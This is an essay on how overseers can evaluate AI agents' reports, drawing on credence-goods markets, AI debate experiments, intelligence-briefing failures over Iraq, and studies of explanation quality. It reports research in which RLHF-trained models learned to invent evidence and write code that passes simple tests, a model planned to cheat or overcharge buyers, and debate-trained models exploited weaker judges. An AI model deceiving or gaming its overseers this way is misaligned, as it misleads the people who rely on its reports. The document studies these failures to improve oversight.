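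Researchers took 348 taxi rides in Athens to measure cheating by drivers. Some posed as locals, some as Greeks from elsewhere who said they didn't know the city, and some as foreigners who said the same in English. *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) reports that most drivers were honest, but that detours were about twice as long for the two groups of strangers as for the locals. Drivers overcharged about 20% of the foreigners, compared with around 5% of the other passengers.

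*Health Services as Credence Goods* (Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel, 2020) describes an experiment in which a patient who needed no treatment visited 180 dentists in Switzerland, 28% of whom recommended treatment. Dentists with shorter waiting times did so more often, which suggests that some were filling empty appointments. The number of competing dentists nearby made no significant difference.

A second opinion should protect buyers, but it didn't in a field experiment by Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2020), in *On the value of second opinions*. They took computers with faulty memory modules to 103 repair shops in four German cities. Some customers only said that the computer wouldn't start, while others added that another shop had diagnosed a hardware problem, or an irreparable one:

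| What the customer said | Repaired | Average price of a successful repair |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't start | 76% | €189 |
| Another shop found a hardware problem | 68% | €212 |
| Another shop found an irreparable hardware problem | 79% | €242 |

The differences in success rates could be due to chance, but the price in the last row was significantly higher than in the first. Bindra and colleagues suggest that shops expected a customer on a second visit to accept any offer, or that the wrong diagnosis made the customer look inexperienced. The experiment tested only the effect of mentioning the first opinion. A buyer might do better by keeping that opinion private and comparing the two afterwards, and the manager should do the same with two advisers.

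An honest agent wouldn't cheat in any of these ways, but it could still overtreat. In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2011), an earlier version of the Athens study, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues point out that a well-meaning car mechanic may replace parts too early out of caution. They chose to study taxis partly because a driver who takes a long detour has no such excuse. The manager can't easily tell whether an expensive pipe study is necessary or merely cautious.

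Balafoutas advises buyers to avoid seeming clueless, for example by inventing a doctor in the family. With an honest agent this would backfire, because a manager who pretended to know about oxidation would receive a report that didn't explain it.

### Liability and verifiability

Dulleck and colleagues tested possible remedies in a laboratory experiment with 936 participants. Each buyer had either a minor or a serious problem, and only the seller could find out which. A cheap treatment solved only minor problems, while an expensive one solved both kinds. In some groups the sellers were liable, so they had to choose a treatment that solved the problem. In others the treatment was verifiable, so buyers could see which one they had received and sellers had to charge the matching price.

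| Rule | Buyers who accepted an offer | Share of possible gains achieved | Serious problems given the cheap treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| **Verifiability** | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| **Liability** | 82% | 84% | Ruled out |
| **Both** | 82% | 81% | Ruled out |

In theory, verifiability should have worked as well as liability, because sellers could have set prices that earned them the same profit on both treatments. Such prices would have removed any reason to cheat and reassured buyers. Only about 4% of the prices sellers set met this condition. Competition between sellers brought in more buyers, but without liability many buyers still received the wrong treatment.

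A log of everything an agent has done resembles verifiability. The manager can see that the agent ordered a pipe study and what it cost, but not whether the city needed one. Liability guarantees the result, which is harder to arrange for drinking water. A developer could promise to pay for the damage if lead levels rose, but payment would come after people had drunk the water. The rule in the experiment prevented the harm altogether, but it also required someone to know what would solve each problem.

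*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) describes a similar market with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the seller. The model often planned to cheat when it was given no goal. When told to maximise everyone's combined earnings, it treated buyers honestly if there was no rule or only verifiability, but still overcharged them under liability, since overcharging moves money from buyer to seller without reducing the total. Most human sellers were honest, though about 30% intended to cheat at least one of their four buyers. Markets were generally less efficient when people bought from the model than when they bought from other people, and the sellers kept more of the gains.

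Erlei then let human sellers delegate their decisions to the model and choose its goal, and many chose combined earnings. When buyers could see the goal, they avoided selfish sellers and the market became much more efficient. When they couldn't, the improvement disappeared. The model is old, but the mechanism depends on the stated goal being the real one, not on the model's abilities. The experiment ensured that the goals matched by putting the stated goal in the model's instructions. A developer can publish the goal it intends a model to have, but training may produce a different one.

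### Two sides of an argument

Goldman's remaining two kinds of evidence are arguments and track records. A layperson usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. But if one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, this suggests that the first knows more. Goldman also mentions quick, smooth replies as a possible sign of expertise, but warns that coached witnesses give them too. This sign is nearly useless for judging language models, because they write fluently whether they are right or wrong.

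Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Experiments usually compare this kind of debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who has to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

In the early experiments, judges answered questions about a story that only the advisers could read. In a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues with human advisers, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* attributes many of the errors in the consultancies to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered with neither the story nor a debate. The same year, Kenton and colleagues used weaker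 language models as judges and found that, when no text was hidden, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

A hidden text gives the judge something solid to rely on, since a debater can quote it. The city manager's advisers know more mainly because they understand more, and two recent experiments come closer to that. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues used unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as the safety of mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The figures are the share of people who chose the right answer:

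| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **COVID-19 claims** | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| **Unfamiliar topics** | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the second experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words for each. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. The debate group's accuracy began below 50%, so even random guessing would have improved it, and it ended not far above 50%. Judges' confidence was still informative. In a pool that also included judges who later discussed their answers in groups, those who were at least 75% confident after reading were right 74% of the time. Combining several people's answers, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%, but letting them discuss the debate did not improve it further.

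Consultancy is a harsh test of an honest agent because it can require an adviser to argue for an answer it disbelieves, which an honest agent never does. But it shows what can happen when such an agent is sincerely wrong. In the COVID-19 experiment, the accuracy of people with mainstream views fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the consultant disagreed with them. A more capable adviser isn't necessarily safer. *Confirmation bias (2025)* describes earlier work in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and were less accurate as a result.

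Debate also becomes less reliable as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but every method did worse as the overseen system got stronger. Replacing the human with a weaker model does not reliably solve this. When Carro and colleagues used AI judges without assigned beliefs, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85% to 79%.

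### Arguments too tangled to expose

Debate is supposed to work because a false argument has a flaw somewhere and the opponent can point to it. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how this can fail, which they called the problem of obfuscated arguments. One debater presents a long argument containing a mistake that neither debater can locate. The opponent may have good reason to think the conclusion is false but can't say which step is wrong.

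Suppose an adviser argues in 100 steps that the lead in a city's pipes will stay where it is, and each step has an independent 99% chance of being right. The whole argument is then sound with a probability of

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

The opponent can truthfully say that the argument probably fails. But when the manager asks about any single step, the opponent has to admit that it is almost certainly right. If only one step is wrong and the manager has time to investigate just one, the chance of picking it is 1%.

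The manager can't simply reject long arguments, because some true conclusions need them. Even an honest agent can mislead the manager by making a mistake in a long calculation and sincerely defending the result.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a partial solution called prover-estimator debate. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator estimates how likely each of them is to be true. The prover then has to choose an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. The estimator only has to give estimates that the prover can't show to be wrong, so it no longer has to find the mistake. The mathematical guarantee holds only for arguments whose conclusion doesn't change when those probabilities change slightly. It doesn't cover the 100-step argument, where lowering each step from 99% to 98% cuts the probability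 of the whole from 37% to 13%.

### Track records

Goldman considers an expert's track record perhaps the best evidence available to a layperson. In 2001, hardly anyone could tell whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone in the city will be able to look up and see. If an expert keeps getting such predictions right, a layperson can establish, without learning any astronomy, that the expert knows something others don't.

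Buyers of repairs seem to benefit from this kind of evidence. Erlei describes a field experiment by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (*Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*) in which customers got better results by using online ratings of computer shops, but not by trying to diagnose the fault themselves.

Goldman notes that a juror can't collect the records of rival witnesses. The city could create such a record for an AI agent by giving it data from 300 earlier decisions elsewhere and comparing its forecasts with what happened. If the agent made no mistakes, its error rate on similar decisions would very probably be below 1%, since an agent with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of getting all 300 right. However, the agent may already have read how those cases turned out, as it surely has for Washington's switch to chloramine. Developers also replace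 models often, and one version's record doesn't automatically apply to the next.

Success on checkable tasks also may not carry over to tasks that nobody can check. When a model is trained to find proofs, a proof assistant rejects its mistakes, but training it to give advice that nobody can test has to rely on what people think of the answer. The two kinds of training could produce very different habits in the same model, and a good record in mathematics would not reveal the difference.

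*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) shows that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve, can make the model's mistakes harder for people to catch. The researchers used RLHF to train models on questions about long passages and on programming problems, then gave people between three and ten minutes to judge each answer. After training, people approved of more answers, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. Although nobody had told them to mislead anyone, the models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

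An honest agent wouldn't invent evidence, but training on approval could still teach it which true points sound most convincing. Debate may reduce the problem. Carro and colleagues describe two studies from 2026 that used debate in training. In one, models became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the weaker model that judged them. In the other, debate led to less of this exploitation than ordinary training on AI feedback did.

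A record of approvals is therefore a poor substitute for a record of correct predictions. The manager can start recording predictions by asking both advisers, before the pipe-loop trial, how much lead they expect in each loop. One correct forecast proves little about either adviser. But if their forecasts differ, the manager can see from the trial which was closer, even without understanding the chemistry.

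## How intelligence analysts brief decision-makers

Governments faced the city manager's problem long before AI agents existed. Intelligence agencies brief leaders who have a few minutes to read, know little about most subjects and cannot check the sources. After some of the worst failures, official inquiries made the files public, so anyone can compare what the analysts knew with what their readers were told.

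### From a raw report to the president's page

The most authoritative US briefing is the National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement by the intelligence agencies. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential inquiry into the errors about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction (WMD), describes how the agencies produce one. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), known as the Butler Review, covers the British system and says more about the early steps. Something can drop out at each one:

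1. **Collection.** An officer writes up what a source said. The source may be repeating a friend's account, so the report can be third- or fourth-hand. To protect the source, the officer leaves out details that would help a reader judge how reliable they are.
2. **Analysis.** Specialists fit the reports into a larger picture. They readily accept reports that match what they already believe and demand more of those that don't.
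3. **Coordination.** The agencies negotiate over a draft, usually for at least a month. In the US an agency that disagrees can add a dissent, but Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee issues a single agreed text.
4. **Key judgements.** The main conclusions go at the front, while much of the evidence and many of the caveats stay in the body. Busy readers often stop at the front.
5. **The daily brief.** Each morning the president receives a set of short articles, the President's Daily Brief. Analysts often base these on the latest reports and not on the estimate. The articles have little room for doubt, and their headlines have none.

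### "Serious possibility" and "fair chance"

In March 1951, a National Intelligence Estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states "a serious possibility" that year. Sherman Kent was on the board that had agreed the wording. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) recalls that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65/35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had in mind. They had agreed on the phrase, but their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

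Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that tied five expressions to numbers. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6. They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. Colleagues whom Kent calls the "poets" objected that many readers take only a general impression from a text, so precision is lost on them. According to the CIA's later introduction to the essay, Kent's attempt to quantify judgements did not prevail. Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, counted the estimative words in key judgements from the 1950s to the 2000s and found that "will" was by far the most common, with over 700 uses.

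Officials also pressed analysts for estimates they couldn't make. If analysts replied that something was impossible to estimate, officials asked what they were paid for, or threatened to go to people who knew less. Kent's office once had to produce tables showing how another country might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that didn't exist yet. The office printed across the tables in red that nobody should use them without the cautionary text, in case somebody separated the two.

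Ten years after the Yugoslavia estimate, the CIA was planning to land Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed forces, evaluated the plan and gave it "a fair chance of ultimate success". But they knew the exile force only from second- and third-hand reports and wanted a team of officers to inspect it, according to the text in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963, Volume X, Cuba*. They also said success would depend on a large popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. President Kennedy and his closest advisers discussed the evaluation on February 8, 1961, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*.

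The journalist Peter Wyden later reported that the general who led the evaluation had meant odds of about 30 to 70. The overall chance is lower if that figure depends on another uncertain event. For example, if the plan had a 30% chance of success with an uprising and none without one, and an uprising was 50% likely, the overall chance was 15%.

The invasion failed within three days. The wording was only one cause. After the "fair chance" assessment, the planners also moved the landing from the town of Trinidad to the Bay of Pigs, so the assessment described a different operation from the one that took place.

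### Iraq's weapons in 90 pages and in fewer

In October 2002, a National Intelligence Estimate concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no evidence that Iraq had restarted the nuclear programme and no significant stocks of the other weapons. The WMD Commission mainly blamed poor collection and analysis. Almost all the information about mobile biological laboratories, for example, came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Analysts could not have corrected this by briefing better, but they could have told readers how weak the evidence was.

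The full estimate did contain many caveats. They became scarcer or harder to find in the versions that people were more likely to read:

| Version | How it treated doubt |
|---|---|
| **Full estimate, 90 pages** | An admission that analysts knew less about the nuclear programme than before the 1991 Gulf War came on page 13, after two statements that Iraq was rebuilding it |
| **Key judgements** | Officials dropped phrases such as "we assess" while trying to match the text to a public paper |
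| **Public version** | "Most analysts" stood in for disagreements between agencies, and a box of confidence levels was missing |
| **President's Daily Brief** | Articles often gave no hint of uncertainty, and some headlines were more alarming than the text |

The second and fourth rows come from the commission, and the third from the Carnegie Endowment (2004). In the missing box, the agencies had stated "low confidence" in their ability to judge when Saddam Hussein would use such weapons or whether he would share them with al-Qaeda.

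Even a careful reader of the full text could have missed how little the agencies agreed, because the phrase "most agencies" hid their disagreement about the evidence. Most of them believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The CIA based this on aluminium tubes that it thought were for enriching uranium, and would not have reached the conclusion without them. The Department of Energy, which had more expertise in nuclear technology, thought the tubes were for something else but considered Iraq's other activities enough evidence. The two agencies therefore reached the same conclusion but rejected each other's argument for it.

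The commission also describes "layering", in which analysts build one judgement on another without carrying the uncertainty forward. One chemical weapons analyst had begun to doubt that Iraq had much of a programme, but Curveball's reports on biological weapons reversed those doubts, on the reasoning that if Iraq was hiding one kind of weapon, it was probably hiding the other. If a conclusion needs three layers to hold, each 75% likely given the ones below, its probability is only 42%, but the reader sees it stated confidently in a single sentence.

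### Forty-five minutes

In September 2002, the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons for which the Joint Intelligence Committee took responsibility. The Committee of Privy Counsellors traced its best-known claim back to the original report:

| Document | The claim |
|---|---|
| **Intelligence report** | Moving chemical or biological munitions into place for an attack takes 20 minutes on average and 45 at most |
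| **Secret assessment** | Such munitions could be with military units and ready to fire within 20–45 minutes |
| **Public dossier** | Iraq's military can deploy these weapons within 45 minutes of a decision to do so |
| **Prime minister's foreword** | Some of the weapons could be ready within 45 minutes of an order to use them |

Each version is fairly close to the one before it. The most important omission came early, when the staff drafting the secret assessment left out their judgement about which munitions the report meant. They didn't know, but judged that it referred to battlefield weapons that soldiers would fetch from nearby stores. Forty-five minutes would be unremarkable for that, and even slow for a well-organised army. Some newspapers took the claim to cover ballistic missiles. Britain's foreign intelligence service later doubted one link in the chain through which the report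 had arrived.

The dossier also left out warnings about the evidence as a whole. In March, the Joint Intelligence Committee had called the intelligence "sporadic and patchy" and acknowledged that there was very little on a nuclear programme. The dossier's corresponding line said that Iraq "continues to work on developing nuclear weapons". The reviewers found that the dossier's judgements went to the outer limits of the intelligence but not beyond them. A summary can therefore mislead even if its writers check every sentence against the original, because readers also draw conclusions from the absence of warnings.

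The lost caveats explain the public's impression better than they explain the government's decisions, because ministers had received the original assessments with the warnings included. A caveat may have no effect even when it reaches the reader. The reviewers were surprised that nobody in government re-evaluated the intelligence in early 2003, as UN inspectors kept finding little.

### Directive 203

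The failure over Iraq and the attacks of September 11, 2001 prompted Congress to act. According to NIU, the intelligence community's own university, a 2004 law required the agencies to evaluate whether their products express uncertainty properly. Intelligence Community Directive 203 put this into practice in 2007. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the office that oversees the US agencies. It fixes the meaning of seven expressions:

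| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Analysts may use a second set of words, such as "remote" and "probable", but must add a disclaimer if they mix the two.

The directive separates likelihood, the chance that something will happen, from confidence, which is how good the basis for that figure is. A coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and confidence in that figure is nearly perfect. An analyst who knows nothing about a foreign election might also say 50%, but with low confidence, and one new report could change the figure completely. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" is easy to misread.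 In *Looking at the Fine Print*, Wheaton uses an estimate on Iran to argue that analysts and readers need a shared vocabulary for likelihood and confidence.

Analysts must also distinguish evidence from assumptions. If an argument depends on an assumption, they must state it, explain what follows if it is wrong and, where appropriate, name signs that would change the judgement. They must assess plausible alternatives, especially when an unlikely event would have serious results. They must describe how good their sources are and point out when a major judgement has changed.

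These rules address several of the mistakes over Iraq. Analysts assumed that Saddam Hussein still had hidden weapons, and they read signs to the contrary as evidence of deception. The directive would have required them to state that assumption and consider the possibility that he had destroyed the weapons, which he had. But a rule can't make people take an alternative seriously when nearly all of them believe the same thing. The directive also calls for a clear main message up front, which again encourages readers to stop there, and it doesn't bind politicians who quote from the finished analysis.

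The scale has weaknesses too. An analyst can truthfully call lead contamination "unlikely" at 21% or at 44%, and a city manager might order a pipe study in one case but not the other. Kent had already noticed that calling a 30% chance "improbable" sounds much more negative than the writer intends.

### Words, numbers or both

A fixed scale works only if readers know it. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues gave 924 people statements that used the directive's expressions. Without a guide, readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time. Putting the range in brackets after the expression raised this to 66%. Neither a table that readers could click to open nor a note that appeared when they moved the mouse over the words helped substantially.

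*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) compared probabilities stated in words, in numbers and in both, in an experiment with 1,202 people. Readers understood numbers better than words. They also understood the combination better than words alone, but no better than numbers alone. Neither experiment tested presidents or ministers, who might learn the scale with practice, though the planning staff that misread "serious possibility" read estimates as part of their job.

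Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) studied hundreds of thousands of forecasts from a geopolitical tournament and found that rounding them to a few broad categories made them less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters. This counts against the objection that numbers suggest more precision than analysts have, which led Kent to abandon a first chart with 11 levels. Another worry is that numbers make leaders overconfident. In experiments with national security professionals, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) found that people who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. But when the professionals had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers increased their overconfidence.

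*ICs Struggle to Express* describes how the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages in two of its main product lines in 1976. Nearly 40 years later, the directive still allowed analysts to use words alone.

### Writing for one reader

Briefers have long adapted to the person they serve. The CIA gave Kennedy a daily summary small enough for a jacket pocket, made films about foreign leaders for Reagan, and put the brief on a tablet for Obama. Such changes help a busy reader, but it is hard to change a brief's form without also changing its content. Under the directive, analysts must make their work relevant to the reader but may not shape their judgements to suit the reader's preferred policy.

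The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any judgement about Iraq. It did find other pressures, some of which arose without anyone asking for a particular answer. Analysts knew that US troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had, so they leaned towards the worst case without telling their readers. Follow-up questions from one senior reader can also mislead others, because the answers often go out as further briefs and the volume may make the subject seem more important than it is. Several briefs may also repeat a single source, and readers may mistake the repetition for confirmation.

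In Britain, officials who normally wrote neutral assessments produced a document that the government wanted to use to argue its case. The Committee of Privy Counsellors concluded that this had strained the officials' objectivity, and asked for clearer lines between assessment and advocacy.

A rule alone is not enough to protect analysts from the officials who read their work. ODNI has an ombuds who hears analysts' complaints in confidence, and later amendments to the directive made this post independent and required yearly training in the standards. But in May 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the acting head of the council that produces the estimates, along with the deputy. The council had recently judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing a criminal gang, which contradicted the White House. Gabbard's office said the aim was to end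 the politicisation of intelligence, while critics saw the dismissals as punishment for an unwelcome finding. Other analysts could reach the critics' conclusion whatever the real reason was.

An agent that learns from approvals gets a similar lesson after every report.

### What an agent could borrow

When an agent checks whether any fact it left out would change the overseer's answer, it can also check for lost caveats. For each claim in the report, it can check whether a reader would assign the same probability as they would after reading its full analysis. The agencies had three weeks for the whole Iraq estimate and were preparing a public paper at the same time, but an agent could repeat this comparison for every draft.

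The agent can also give a probability and state the evidence for it separately. In the model decision report, the agent wrote that the city's pH treatment would "probably" not protect the pipes after the switch. It could instead write, using invented figures here: "There is about a 75% chance that pH treatment alone will not protect the pipes. This figure comes from two other cities, and nobody has tested your pipes." The manager can then see that a pipe study would replace the weakest part of the evidence. If both cities' results come from the same laboratory, the agent should say so, or the manager may count one source twice.

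Other parts of the institution are harder to copy. A president can compare the briefers' account with those of diplomats, allies and the press, and can question the agency that dissented, but the city manager may have only the agent. Kent could also ask his colleagues what odds they had meant, but a model's later account of what it meant by "likely" may be wrong, so it should state the odds as a number from the start.

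The biggest difference between intelligence analysts and an agent asking for permission is that the analysts don't carry out the decision. They can describe a risk and leave the policy to others. The agent recommends an action that it will then take, so its report mixes assessment with advocacy. To separate the two, a city could have one agent propose the plan and another, built on a different model, assess the risks.

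An agent that carries out the plan itself has one advantage over the Joint Chiefs, who had no control over what became of a plan after they called its chances "fair". Just before acting, the agent can check that the plan is still the one the overseer approved and that its assumptions still hold. If the city has since changed its pH treatment, the agent can stop and ask again.

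## Measuring whether an explanation worked

A manager may still approve the wrong plans even if an agent gives its odds as numbers, addresses the manager's own alternative and restores every lost caveat. Checking whether the explanations worked requires measuring what people do after they read the agent's reports. The choice of measure matters because developers tend to get more of whatever they reward.

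### The report that wins the most approvals

Suppose an agent sends its overseer 100 requests. Ninety are sound, and each earns 1 point if the overseer approves it. Ten are harmful, and each loses 20 points if the overseer approves it. A refusal scores zero. The agent could write its reports in three styles:

| Style of report | Sound requests approved | Harmful requests approved | Approval rate | Correct answers | Points |
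|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 89.5% | −34.5 |
| **More persuasive** | 99% | 90% | 98.1% | 90.1% | −90.9 |
| **More informative** | 90% | 10% | 82% | 90% | +61 |
| **None (refuse everything)** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0 |

With ordinary reports, the overseer gains 85.5 points from sound requests and loses 120 by approving six of the ten harmful ones. With persuasive reports, the overseer gains 3.6 more points from sound requests but approves three more harmful ones, losing another 60. With informative reports, the overseer rejects a few sound requests and nine of the ten harmful ones.

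Approval rate ranks the three styles in the reverse of the correct order. Sound requests outnumber harmful ones nine to one, so they largely determine the approval rate, even though the result depends mostly on the harmful ones. An agent that learned from approvals would move from the ordinary style to the persuasive one and never try the informative one.

Counting correct answers doesn't solve this. It treats approving a harmful request as no worse than refusing a sound one, so the persuasive style comes out slightly ahead. A useful score has to include the stakes. If the overseer approves a share $g$ of the sound requests and a share $b$ of the harmful ones, the score is

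$$90g - 200b$$

This is positive only if $b$ is less than 0.45 times $g$. An overseer who approves 95% of the sound requests must refuse more than 57% of the harmful ones to do better than one who refuses everything. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

### Seven measures

The score requires knowing which requests are harmful, which people rarely do outside a test. Researchers therefore often measure something easier:

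| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Satisfaction** | Whether readers like the report and find it clear | Whether they understood it or decided well |
| **Approval rate** | How often the agent gets its way | Whether it should have |
| **Teach-back** | Whether readers can give the reasons in their own words | Whether the reasons are good, and anything readers grasp but can't put into words |
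| **Simulatability** | Whether readers can predict what the agent would do in another case | Whether the agent would be right to do it |
| **Detection of planted faults** | Whether readers notice known mistakes | Mistakes that nobody thought to plant |
| **Decision quality** | Whether the answers lead to good results, given the stakes | Why they do or don't |
| **Unaided performance later** | What readers learned | Help that worked once without teaching anything |

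*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness (whether it reflects how the model reached its answer), plausibility (whether people find it understandable) and utility (whether it helps them achieve their goals). An explanation can have any of these without the others. Satisfaction mostly measures plausibility, and decision quality measures utility.

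### What readers say about an explanation

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI system's verdicts on factual claims, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants read an explanation of the verdict, some read an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and some saw only the verdict and the system's certainty as a percentage. Everyone could click to open two pieces of evidence.

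| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Helpfulness, out of 5** | 3.88 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| **Wrong verdicts accepted** | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| **Evidence documents: opened all** | 57% | 55% | 83% |

People found both kinds of explanation significantly more helpful than none, but the differences in how often they accepted wrong verdicts could be due to chance. They also seem to have used the explanations in place of some of their checking, which did no measurable harm here, perhaps because the evidence was so easy to open. A satisfaction survey alone would have shown a clear success, because it would not have measured checking or the acceptance of wrong verdicts.

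### Predicting what the system will do

Simulatability is how well a person who has read an explanation can predict what the system will do. Lumbroso's reconstruction test uses the same idea. Good predictions are harder to fake than a high rating, but neither simulatability nor the reconstruction test shows that the system's decisions are good.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested the language model GPT-4's explanations of its own answers. The 28 participants read a yes-or-no question and the model's answer, then predicted its answer to a changed version of the question. For example, if the original asked whether a cheetah could outrun a car, the new one might ask about a sports car. Participants predicted 61.4% of the answers correctly without the explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Their confidence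 rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale when they had the explanations.

The participants' notes suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a convincing detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs and wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

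An explanation can also be wrong about the system. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied this in an experiment with 200 people. Participants saw wavy curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. The AI looked at one short stretch of each curve and checked whether it contained a peak or a valley. A coloured band was supposed to show participants which stretch mattered, but in three of the four groups the researchers shifted it partly off target. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's choice for 20 more:

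| Overlap between the band and the right stretch | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would have given 50%, so people learned almost nothing from a band that was 70% right. Yet 40% of that group agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of the group with perfect bands. Readers of an honest agent's report may likewise fail to notice when the agent's account of its reasons is partly wrong. But a written report differs from a coloured band, and its readers may be able to use the parts that are right.

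Baer and colleagues also asked participants to describe the AI's rule in their own words, which is close to teach-back. In the group with perfect bands, 14 of the 51 participants described it correctly, and 12 of those 14 predicted at least 80% of the choices. Another 11 also reached 80% but described the wrong rule or none, so teach-back can miss people who have learned something useful. In the 85% group, only 8 of the 17 people who described the rule correctly predicted at least 80% of the choices, so people who know a rule can't always apply it.

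### When a language model replaces the reader

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly ask a language model to read the explanation and make the prediction instead. In their study of self-explanations, Hong and Roth found that explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. People gained two points, but on a narrower set of questions. On the questions both answered, the model's yes-or-no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time.

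*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a language model can predict another model's decisions without using the explanation. In the tests, the predictor had to say how a classifier would label texts, such as whether it would label a biography as that of a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier had labelled half of them wrongly, which means that always giving the correct label would score 50%. On several sets of texts, the predictor scored above 70% when it knew only the task and the names of the classes. It apparently classified the texts itself and made many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

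The quality of the explanations then hardly mattered. One method described the class "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another gave "scholarship" and "professor" as signs against it. Both led to the same average score of 71.2% on the three medical professions.

Hiding the class names stops the stand-in from classifying a text by itself, because it doesn't know what "Class 0" is, unless the explanation reveals the name. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that gave only the true class name, and it beat every real method although it explained nothing about the model. They recommend including an empty explanation of this kind in every test, using several different models as readers, and choosing many cases that the explained model gets wrong.

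Another experiment suggests that a stand-in can also learn the wrong thing from an explanation. In Hong and Roth (2026), *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a language model predicted how other models would answer questions about a passage. Reading a model's step-by-step reasoning raised exact matches by 18 to 24 percentage points, while reading a fluent rewriting of the most influential evidence raised them by only about two. But one model's reasoning also improved predictions of different models' answers by about 18 points, compared with 24 for its own, so most of the benefit probably came from information about the passage rather than about how that model reaches its answers.

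An agent can still use stand-ins to discard bad drafts cheaply. It shouldn't treat their success as evidence that the city manager will understand.

### Finding planted faults

A tester who plants faults knows the right answer in advance. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an experiment in which experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had changed some of the ratings. The experts caught 29% of the errors when a rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. They agreed much less with the planted errors than with correct ratings, but they revised their own ratings at similar rates, in 21% of cases when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right. A test should therefore record both what people notice and what they decide.

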